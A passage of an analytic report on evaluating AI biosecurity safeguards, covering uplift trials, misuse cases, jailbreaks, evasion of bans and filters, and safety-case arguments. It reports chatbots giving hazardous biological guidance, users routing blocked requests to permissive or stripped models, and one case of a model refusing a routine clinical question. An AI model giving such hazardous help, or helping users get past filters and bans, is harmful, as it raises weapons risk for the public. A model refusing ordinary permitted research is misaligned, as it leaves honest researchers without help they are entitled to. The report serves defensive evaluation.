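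Zhang and colleagues found a large gain with safeguards on, while OpenAI did not. The difference in tasks may partly explain this. OpenAI asked directly about producing two dangerous agents, which its safeguards are meant to prevent, while Zhang and colleagues mostly tested general skills and knowledge. But participants in Zhang and colleagues' study also had more time and a choice of models, so the comparison can't show how much the safeguards contributed.

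### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has tested whether its models help people plan a biological attack. In a trial described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

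According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. With ten people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size d is about 1.1 or more, nearly twice the effect OpenAI designed its quizzes to detect. A negative result from such a small trial would therefore have given little reassurance, though a positive one is still a reason for caution.

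Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, also question how Anthropic defined a worrying result. The internet group scored 25%, and one of Anthropic's thresholds for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift. If scores could not exceed 100%, the highest possible uplift was fourfold, so no model could have crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the range of scores or the rubric, so readers can't tell whether the threshold was reachable.

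In one of Anthropic's 2026 trials of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorate-level training but no weapons expertise wrote virology protocols. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's system card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. None of the protocols was complete. Mythos Preview seems to have helped more than the older models, but protocols written with Opus 4.6 had more failures than those written with its predecessor, so chance or differences between participants may explain some of the difference.

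The other trial concerned plans for a biological catastrophe. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary from the same website, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. Here, too, the number of participants matters. If there were 30, a true success rate of almost 10% could still have produced no successes. The criterion was also demanding, since it would have excluded a plan that AI had greatly improved but that still had one serious flaw, even though the participant might later have found the flaw.

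In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Recall matters more for such a model, because each hazardous answer the filter misses can be more useful to the recipient.

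### What knowledge benchmarks can stand in for

Trials with people are slow, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks that test the model alone. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Models now match or beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the benchmarks can rarely rule out danger.

Some benchmarks are closer to laboratory work than others. Of the three that developers use most, Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative, because its questions require experience that is hard to find in print. This is the practical virology test in Zhang and colleagues' study. Part of another of the three, LAB-Bench, tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. The questions in the third, WMDP, which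 Glukhov and colleagues used to measure leakage, are more like those in a science quiz.

A model's high benchmark score leads to real ability only if a person can get the knowledge out of the model and then use it in physical work. Zhang and colleagues found a shortfall at the first step. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored higher than the best model alone, at 27.8% compared with 21.1%.

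The laboratory trial suggests further losses at the second step. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet AI access did not measurably raise the share of novices who completed the core sequence. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, such as a photo of their cells or equipment. Participants who used AI more did no better in cell culture.

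Laboratory trials can also overstate or understate risk. Hong and colleagues provided the building, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, so the trial may overstate what a novice could achieve in practice. It may also understate this, because it lasted only eight weeks and a determined attacker might learn to use AI better than a paid volunteer. METR concludes that such trials should not be the only basis for judging risk.

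Even a well-measured uplift does not imply an equal increase in harm, because an attacker also needs intent, materials and a way to avoid detection. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is the forecasters' opinion rather than a measurement.

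### Chemistry and newer models

None of these trials tested the production of a chemical weapon. The abrin quiz comes closest, since abrin is a toxin rather than a living agent, but extracting a plant toxin has little in common with making a nerve agent. OpenAI uses its biological evaluations as indicators of both biological and chemical risk. This is a reasonable way to decide when to add safeguards, because a model that is strong in one science is often strong in the other, but it does not estimate uplift in chemistry.

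Laboratory evidence also goes out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, and its participants used models that are now more than a year old. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each release. This could work for models that developers run on their own servers, because they can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, but it would be too late for models whose weights are already public.

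Developers have apparently not yet published a laboratory trial of models released in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a large laboratory study of novices in *Latest from the FMF*, funded jointly with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The funders and design match those of the trial by Hong and colleagues, so this is probably that completed trial, not a forthcoming one.

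In the Irish Times article *Artificial intelligence* (September 2026), Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that measuring a jump in biological ability typically takes "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, less than its estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and considers skilled staff the scarcer resource. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND says in the same article that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a biological weapon.

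## What deployed systems reveal about missed content

No trial can let volunteers plan a real attack, but developers can look for people who use a model to plan one. Evidence from real use doesn't rely on artificial test questions or on volunteers acting out a motive they don't have. However, almost all of it comes from cases that somebody noticed, so it can prove that hazardous content got past a filter but can't show how much did.

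### How developers learn of a miss

A filter's log of blocked requests shows what people tried to get, but it cannot include the content the filter missed, so developers have to find that in other ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Bug reports can reveal failures in the software around a classifier, such as the error that let Anthropic's red-teamers receive text after the classifier raised a flag. Journalists, security companies and the police sometimes report other failures.

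None of these sources includes a count of what it missed. If a developer bans 50 accounts for biological misuse one year and 100 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have hired twice as many investigators. Developers also publish only some of what they find. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, choosing only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* calls its selection of cases "a limited snapshot". Neither publication is about biology, but published biological cases go through the same kind of selection.

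### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five research projects that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence about its own platform before. It chose the cases because they were notable, and it withheld many technical details and the names of the institutions and countries.

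| Project | What the classifier did | Help the user got from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests that first drew attention | Editing of research documents, some weeks later |
| Avian influenza | Confined the work to weaker models, according to Anthropic | Weeks of planning and data analysis |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Did not block it | A complete grant application |
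| Venom peptides | Mostly did not block it | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly did not block it | Computational design and progress reports |

In May 2026, the classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the work would take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped to edit documents from the same research. Blocking the original requests therefore did not keep the project from getting help, but it was still valuable because it led investigators to a platform they might otherwise have missed.

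The second project concerned how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models and have less strict safeguards. Anthropic says the researcher had to use these models because its classifiers blocked such work on stronger ones. It estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. But people also use older models out of habit or to save money, so the choice of model alone doesn't prove that the classifiers were the reason. Even if they were, they made the help less useful but did not prevent it.

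In the remaining cases, investigators found work that the classifier had let through. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. The application focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The venom project aimed to develop painkillers and other medicines, but its catalogue also included starting points for paralysing compounds. In the last project, the researcher asked Claude to describe some of the agents vaguely in progress reports.

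Anthropic says that letting the two toxin projects through was "by design". It built the classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but the users on these projects were trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic banned their accounts for breaking its rules on regional access, so a count of accounts banned for biological content would leave out both projects.

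The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* shows how easily people can confuse banning an account with blocking a harmful response. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it found, but in four of the five cases Claude had already helped with the research. Anthropic reports no biological case involving its Fable or Mythos models, some of which have stronger safeguards. That could be because the safeguards worked or because misuse went undetected.

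### Known cases without a clear label

These cases can't yield a recall figure, even for the five projects alone. An assessor who considers all five hazardous and counts only the first as caught would report a recall of 20%. Another, following Anthropic's policy, might leave out the three permitted projects, and would report 100% if they also counted confinement to weaker models as a success and overlooked the later editing help.

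Knowing more about the scientists might not settle the matter. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times. Anthropic compares the problem with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where thousands of researchers worked without knowing its overall purpose. A scientist in such a programme could truthfully describe the work as defensive and still be contributing to a weapon.

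A tester can avoid judging intent by labelling only the text, but the right response to a dual-use request, like those in BioTIER, depends on who is asking. Anthropic concludes that filters should restrict the most dangerous content and that only verified users should get other advanced biological help. That division seems right, though Marshall and colleagues found little guidance on how developers should manage such access.

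### Answers that reached the press

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested an unreleased model for an AI company. He said it produced a detailed plan for an attack, including steps he had not thought to ask about. The company then added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot, so readers can't check whether the released version had the same weakness.

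Other conversations involved products already available to the public. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared worrying answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and got 8,000 words of instructions. He said they contained errors but could still have helped someone with malicious intent.

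The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its own biologists had judged Esvelt's Gemini conversations harmless and the information in them public. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. That is plausible, since SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro became more likely to refuse hazardous prompts, but it does not show that the earlier answers were safe.

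The newspaper showed the conversations to seven outside experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, said the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic disagreed with Esvelt about a toxin recipe from Claude, distinguishing plausible text from what a person would need to act. These judgements partly concern different users. An answer useless to a novice might save an expert a week, so a reference label has to specify whom the answer might help.

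The newspaper withheld the most dangerous details, which was responsible but leaves readers dependent on the experts it chose. Those seven experts read conversations that scientists had selected because they were alarming, so they can establish that some answers were worrying but can't estimate how often ordinary users get such answers. A sounder test of their judgement would have them rate a mix of these conversations and routine ones without knowing which were which. Outsiders could then see how often the experts agreed and how many routine answers they also found alarming, without reading the conversations.

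In July 2026, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought high school biology students could follow. The company suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, which the law did not require. According to Digital Trends, experts in biology and terrorism who examined some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate.

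"Hundreds" refers to the people known to have asked, not to those who got a hazardous answer. Even if reporters had counted both groups, verification bias could distort the miss rate, because the counts would include only users whose conversations someone had found. The rate would look too high if reviewers had focused on conversations that ended badly, and too low if the requests that got past the filter were also the hardest for reviewers to find.

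Executives had told staff that ChatGPT should not refuse too often, because that would block health researchers, according to The Decoder. The concern was reasonable, since Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends. But a company that relaxes its filter to help such researchers should expect the filter to miss more hazardous content, and should look harder for what it misses.

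The same investigation described a test in which researchers at Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges. The UK AI Security Institute found that an expert needed more than seven hours to defeat one leading system's biological safeguards. Both results may be correct, because the institute was looking for a universal jailbreak, which is much harder to find than one worrying answer.

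In a police case in India, an investigator told The New York Times that a physician accused of trying to extract ricin had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment. Even though the suspect is known, nobody outside the investigation and the companies can tell without the conversations whether a filter missed hazardous content or correctly released a general answer.

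### Requests that go to another model

A filter's recall applies only to the system it runs on, and a user whose request it blocks can ask another model. When Claude would refuse a biological request, the platform in Anthropic's first case automatically sent it to more permissive models. Anthropic would record a successful block, or nothing if the request never reached Claude, even though the user got an answer.

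If each user makes one hazardous request and those who are blocked may try one other model, the share who end up with an answer is

exposure = (1 − recall) + recall × share who try elsewhere × chance that the other model answers.

Suppose half of the blocked users try another model, which answers 80% of the time. At 96% recall, exposure is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 42%. Raising recall to 99% lowers exposure only to about 41%. The first filter still helps if the other model gives worse answers, as Anthropic believes happened in the avian influenza case.

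A small comparison suggests that the model a researcher turns to after a refusal isn't always worse. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how a scientist asked several models a routine question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A colleague with expertise in the subject gave Claude Opus 5's answer 75%, and gave 85% to answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents and took less than four minutes. One question with one grader can't rank the models, but the case does show that a false alarm can send an honest researcher to a model whose use the first developer can't observe.

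Users can also switch between one company's models. When The New York Times asked Claude about an agricultural pathogen, the newer model refused and suggested continuing with an older one. Anthropic said this was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The older model still gave details about the conditions in which the pathogen could destroy crops. If recall were measured on the newer model alone, that exchange would count as a success.

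Blocked users can also turn to open-weight models. Steph Guerra of RAND says her team found that several of these models were about as capable as frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She gives no figure for the cost, and she stresses that information is only one small step towards an attack. The findings undermine any estimate of exposure that assumes a blocked user has no other model to use, but they do not show that the modified models would enable a weapon.

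A larger survey had similar results. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests of more than 130 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit. All the models with their safeguards removed failed the tests. One of Meta's small models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 out of 100 for safety in its original form and about 3 without its safeguards. The benchmark covers terrorism in general and measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it.

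Results for a small model from 2024 may not carry over to the largest ones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that removing refusals from frontier-scale models is uncertain and often degrades them. This is hard to reconcile with Guerra's description of the task as trivial. To resolve the disagreement, testers would have to measure each model's biological ability before and after removing refusals, as well as its refusal rate.

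Developers can't withdraw open-weight models that people have already downloaded. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reported in September that the security company Mindgard had got two Kimi models to discuss making biological weapons. Moonshot, their developer, began an internal review and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Moonshot can improve the service it runs, but that would not change existing copies of Kimi K3, which is also available as an open-weight model.

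Developers also see much less of what people do with such copies. Anthropic could investigate its five cases partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Evaluation before release does not make up for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the evaluation practices it proposes, while most met none.

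Since no company sees all the models a person uses, RAND (2026) recommends that companies and governments share warning signs and look for activity that seems suspicious only in combination. Anthropic shared its findings about the first platform with the other AI developers affected. Sharing information can help link a refusal at one company to an answer at another, but only if both keep enough information to recognise the same user.

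### What a random audit would add

Bans and news reports can't replace an expert review of a random sample of what the filter released. The sample has to be very large when hazards are rare, but even a modest one could expose a common failure that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity for use associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. This was a sensible way to look for threats, but nobody can extrapolate the result to all of Claude's traffic, because Anthropic searched where it expected to find problems.

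An audit of biological misuse should sample whole conversations or accounts as well as single messages. A single message from the thousands in the avian influenza case might have looked like routine data analysis. Account-level samples can also be misleading. In the orthopoxvirus case, a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, so reviewers would need to separate those customers before judging what any one of them had learned.

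Privacy and retention rules limit what reviewers can read. A service with zero data retention does not store the content of conversations, so experts cannot sample it later. Anthropic says the platform in its first case used such a service to hide content, and that the platform's users continued to reach Claude after the bans through partners offering zero retention. An audit of stored conversations would have missed this traffic, no matter how many conversations the experts read.

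Suppose an audit shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of stored outputs are hazardous, but the developer does not store 10% of its outputs. The audit can't rule out that all of the unstored outputs are hazardous, so without further assumptions the upper limit for all outputs is 0.9 × 0.1% + 10%, or about 10.1%. The true share would almost certainly be far lower, but the developer would need other evidence to show it. An automated judge could score the unstored outputs before the system deletes them and keep only the totals, but experts could not then check its mistakes.

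Reading stored conversations at random also invades privacy, because most come from people who have done nothing suspicious, and some contain medical or commercial secrets. Developers can remove names and restrict who reads the text, but removing too much may hide the institution or earlier exchanges that made a case worrying. Anthropic came to suspect the chikungunya project partly because of where the work would take place.

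Developers can study real traffic on a large scale despite these limits. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour occurred after release, but this was not an expert check for missed biological hazards. Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's report on disrupted accounts is a random audit of what a hazard filter let through. A developer that publishes such an audit should state which traffic it left out, because people who want to avoid detection have a reason to put their requests there.

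## Combining the evidence into a bounded safety claim

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can audit what its filter misses in real use, so they combine labelled tests, red-teaming and trials into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed arguments of this kind. Both companies expect that someone would need weeks or months of AI help to cause severe harm, and argue that their safeguards would prevent or interrupt help on that scale. Neither claims that its models' outputs will contain no hazardous content.

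### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company considered the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 sufficient. Its ASL-3 standard requires robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says that nobody can yet quantify this risk from real-world statistics, so it interprets the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. The standard mentions a high recall rate only as an example of what layered defence might involve.

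Anthropic chose not to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or single common facts because it assumes that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. After consulting biosecurity experts, it concluded that AI could contribute mostly to long processes that require repeated interactions. It therefore assumes that an attacker would need a jailbreak that keeps working without making the answers much worse.

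Anthropic considers seven ways to get such help. The most likely is a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. An attacker could also discover a jailbreak alone, get one from someone else, misuse a trusted customer's access, steal the model, use a copy that someone else stole, or piece together answers to seemingly harmless questions. Anthropic judges these six unlikely, mostly by reasoning about what each would require. It expects highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10–20% of days.

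OpenAI claimed that users of ChatGPT agent cannot cause severe harm through the routes in its threat model while the safeguards are in place. It also claimed that it would detect and respond to any misuse that got past the safeguards before severe harm resulted, and that security controls further reduce the chance of someone stealing an unguarded version. "Cannot" is stronger than the evidence supports, since OpenAI accepts that people may discover new universal jailbreaks after release. Its argument therefore depends heavily on detecting misuse in time.

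### Whether an attacker needs weeks of help

A non-expert might use a model briefly to draw up a plan, then spend months carrying it out without AI. Anthropic provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis because it thinks an attacker would benefit far more from ongoing advice, though it acknowledges that it may be wrong. That assumption is plausible for laboratory work, where problems appear along the way, but less so for choosing a method at the start.

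If a short period of access is enough, an effective jailbreak being public one day in ten is worrying. Suppose each day has an independent 10% chance of this happening. Someone with a 30-day project would have a 96% chance of at least one such day and would get three on average, and they could ask dozens of questions on each. If jailbreaks instead stayed public for long stretches with longer gaps between them, fewer people would find one in time, but those who did could use it for longer.

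Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks usually make a model less useful, and it tested one jailbreak in a trial with three groups of eight people. Participants had backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology, and they were given up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. People who used a guarded model with the jailbreak got an extra day because of technical problems, but they still did about as well as people with only the internet. People with an unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups.

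The gap between the guarded and unguarded models is good evidence that this jailbreak made the model much less useful. The similarity between the jailbreak group and the internet group is much weaker evidence, because with eight people per group, only a very large difference was likely to show up. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks reduce the model's usefulness as much.

### Whether the layers fail together

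An attacker may have to get past the model's refusals, the filter and the account reviews that can lead to bans. These layers are unlikely to fail independently. OpenAI used one taxonomy of biological content to train ChatGPT agent to refuse, to build its filter and to identify accounts for review. A hazardous request that the taxonomy wrongly classifies as low-risk could get past all three.

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of hazardous requests. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of hazardous requests would get past all three. But if the taxonomy they all apply wrongly permits 2% of hazardous requests, at least 2% will get through, which is 20 times as many. Applying the taxonomy more accurately won't bring the rate below 2%.

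Testing attacks on the complete system gives better evidence than multiplying the miss rates of its layers, because the tests reflect any weaknesses the layers share. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, which shows that every layer can fail at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure their resistance to new attacks.

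Measures that use different information from the filter are more likely to catch what it misses. Anthropic pays outside companies to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and offers rewards of up to $26,000 to people who report one. These measures don't require a classifier to recognise the hazardous text, but they fail if an attacker finds a jailbreak and tells nobody.

### Whether detection comes before harm

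A long project gives a developer many chances to notice misuse. If each session has an independent 5% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker has only a 13% chance of completing 40 sessions. But a monitor that misses an attacker's method in the first session will probably miss it in the fortieth too. If a tenth of attackers use a method that the monitor misses every time, at least a tenth will finish, however many sessions they need.

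Even after a timely ban, a user still has any answers they saved and may regain access. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the operator of the banned platform regained access within days. OpenAI's two-day exercise, in which staff banned every active red-teamer, therefore tested only part of what OpenAI must show to support its argument. A fuller test would measure how much useful help people got before the ban and how soon they could return.

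Repairs can be fast once the developer knows about a jailbreak. Anthropic can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, though deploying it may take days. It expects to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days, and allows weeks or months for those that need a redesign.

To test this kind of repair, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the false alarm rate on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The test shows that a repair can stop attacks similar to known ones, but as in Anthropic's earlier test on old prompts, attackers had no chance to adapt to the new classifier.

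These repair times also start when the developer learns of the jailbreak. If someone uses it secretly for 60 days, cutting the repair time from ten days to one shortens the total exposure from 70 days to 61. A developer who argues that rapid repair limits harm needs evidence about how long jailbreaks go undetected as well as how long repairs take.

### An example of a complete safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability from arguments that safeguards control an ability it has. Filter recall can matter only to the second type of argument.

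The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for testing such safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps for a hypothetical developer.

| Recommended step | What the hypothetical developer does |
|---|---|
| State the requirement, the attacker and the assumptions | Keeps the added risk from novices below a set threshold. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. |
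| List the safeguards | Uses refusal training, identity checks, classifiers, bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily updates |
| Gather evidence that they work | Measures how long red-teamers need to get answers, and estimates the resulting risk |
| Plan regular reassessment | Continues red-teaming after release and corrects a dangerous deployment within a month |
| Decide whether the evidence and plan are sufficient | Links every claim to its evidence in a written argument |

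The institute also recommends that outside experts gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

In the example, specialists write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer each one. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's) and plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

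Bans would interrupt this measurement, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds the time an attacker would need to get a new account to their totals. A separate team measures that time, and experts then adjust it for methods that would be illegal for the testers to use.

The developer feeds these times into a model of risk:

annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

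Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The added risk is the result with the guarded model minus the result with no model. (The printed formula for the second case uses the success curve of the unguarded model. This must be a slip, because the added risk could then never be positive.)

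Safeguards reduce risk in this model by making each stage take longer. If an attacker can make Q useful requests a day without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, where E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards. At five requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days. If evasion adds 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days, and someone willing to spend only 40 will give up before reaching that chance of success.

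Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example inputs, risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use the model's help. A developer who needs one month to respond would therefore have two months to notice the jailbreak. There might be no such delay for a weapon that requires only a few answers, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

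This is the clearest published example of how red-team results could feed into a decision, but its reliability depends on its inputs. The evidence for many of its claims is expert assessment, including the claims that the test requests represent real ones and that the risk model is cautious. The model assumes that attackers would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the AI affects only how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can choose cautious inputs. They call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution would lead to false alarms and needless burdens on companies.

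### What critics find missing

The blog AI Lab Watch reviewed the companies' arguments in the 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. It found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their filters were robust, but "not a full valid safety case". Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI had not explained what its filters did. The post also questioned whether companies keep their safeguards on all the time and protect their models well enough from theft. Anyone with a stolen copy of a model can remove the filter, and the filter's recall would then no longer matter.

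Anthropic published a redacted version of its safeguards report, and keeps its detailed threat models and its documentation for other companies' platforms internal. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report. Secrecy about routes to a weapon is justified, but it prevents readers from checking whether a company has considered the right routes. Ho and Berg accept that companies may withhold details of their biological evaluations to avoid spreading hazardous information, but doubt that this is the only reason.

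Promises about future action are another weak point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' safety policies, found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Clymer and colleagues' example depends on the developer restricting access within a month if repairs fail, so a policy under which the developer only "may consider" restricting access would not support the example's safety claim.

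### An illustrative estimate

To see how much recall matters to the final risk, consider one guarded model for one year. Every input here is invented. The expected number of added attacks is

N × A × F × U,

where N is the number of people who make a serious attempt, A is the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards, F is the chance that the developer fails to stop that person in time, and U is the amount by which sustained help raises the chance of a successful attack.

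The chance of getting past the safeguards depends on effort:

A = 1 − (1 − o) × e^(−h/H).

Each person is willing to spend h hours, and finding a working jailbreak takes H hours on average. The term e^(−h/H) is the chance of not finding one in that time, assuming the chance of success is the same every hour. The chance of getting in some other way, such as through a public jailbreak or a borrowed account, is o.

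With the central inputs in the table, A is 8.7%. Multiplying A by F gives 2.6% of those who try getting sustained help, or about one person every four years. The result is 1.3 added attacks per 1,000 years. The last two columns give the result when one input takes its favourable or adverse value and the others stay the same.

| Invented input | Favourable | Central | Adverse | Attacks per 1,000 years, favourable | Attacks per 1,000 years, adverse |
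|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who try each year (N) | 2 | 10 | 50 | 0.26 | 6.5 |
| Hours each will spend (h) | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.89 | 3.3 |
| Hours needed on average (H) | 2,500 | 500 | 100 | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| Chance of another way in (o) | 1% | 5% | 25% | 0.73 | 4.2 |
| Chance of not being stopped in time (F) | 10% | 30% | 90% | 0.44 | 3.9 |
| Added chance of success (U) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.13 | 13 |

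The added chance of success affects the result most, by a factor of 100. Its range is wide because no trial has measured it, and the largest laboratory trial was inconclusive even for harmless stand-in tasks. The number of people who try comes next, with a factor of 25. Red-teaming can narrow the range for H, but H changes the result by a factor of only about four.

The model gives about one added attack in 800,000 years with all six inputs at their favourable values and more than one a year with all six at their adverse values, but both extremes are unlikely. If each range is a 90% interval and the inputs are independent, a rough calculation gives a combined range from one added attack in 20,000 years to one in 25 years. A developer that would tolerate one added attack per century could not claim to have met that limit, even though the central estimate is about one in 760 years.

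Suppose the developer raises the filter's recall on a labelled test from 96% to 99%. If the additional catches are all ordinary requests and the filter is no harder to jailbreak, the estimate stays at 1.3 attacks per 1,000 years. If jailbreaks instead become four times as hard to find because the miss rate has fallen to a quarter, the estimate falls to 0.9. Even a filter that nobody could jailbreak on their own would lower it only to 0.75, because people could still use the other ways in. Reducing the chance of failing to stop an attacker in time from 30% to 10% would lower the estimate from 1.3 to 0.44.

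Better recall would help more if the filter were easy to defeat and attackers had few other routes. With H at 100 hours and o at 1%, making jailbreaks four times as hard to find cuts the estimate by more than two thirds. A developer with a weak filter should therefore improve it first, while one with a strong filter may gain more from faster detection or tighter control of accounts.

### A template for a calibrated claim

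The number of attackers and the added chance of success matter most in this estimate and are the hardest inputs to measure. A developer can avoid estimating either by bounding how many people get sustained hazardous help instead of how many attacks result. This claim is narrower, but testers can check it.

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System version | Model 4.2 with filter 7 at its current threshold |
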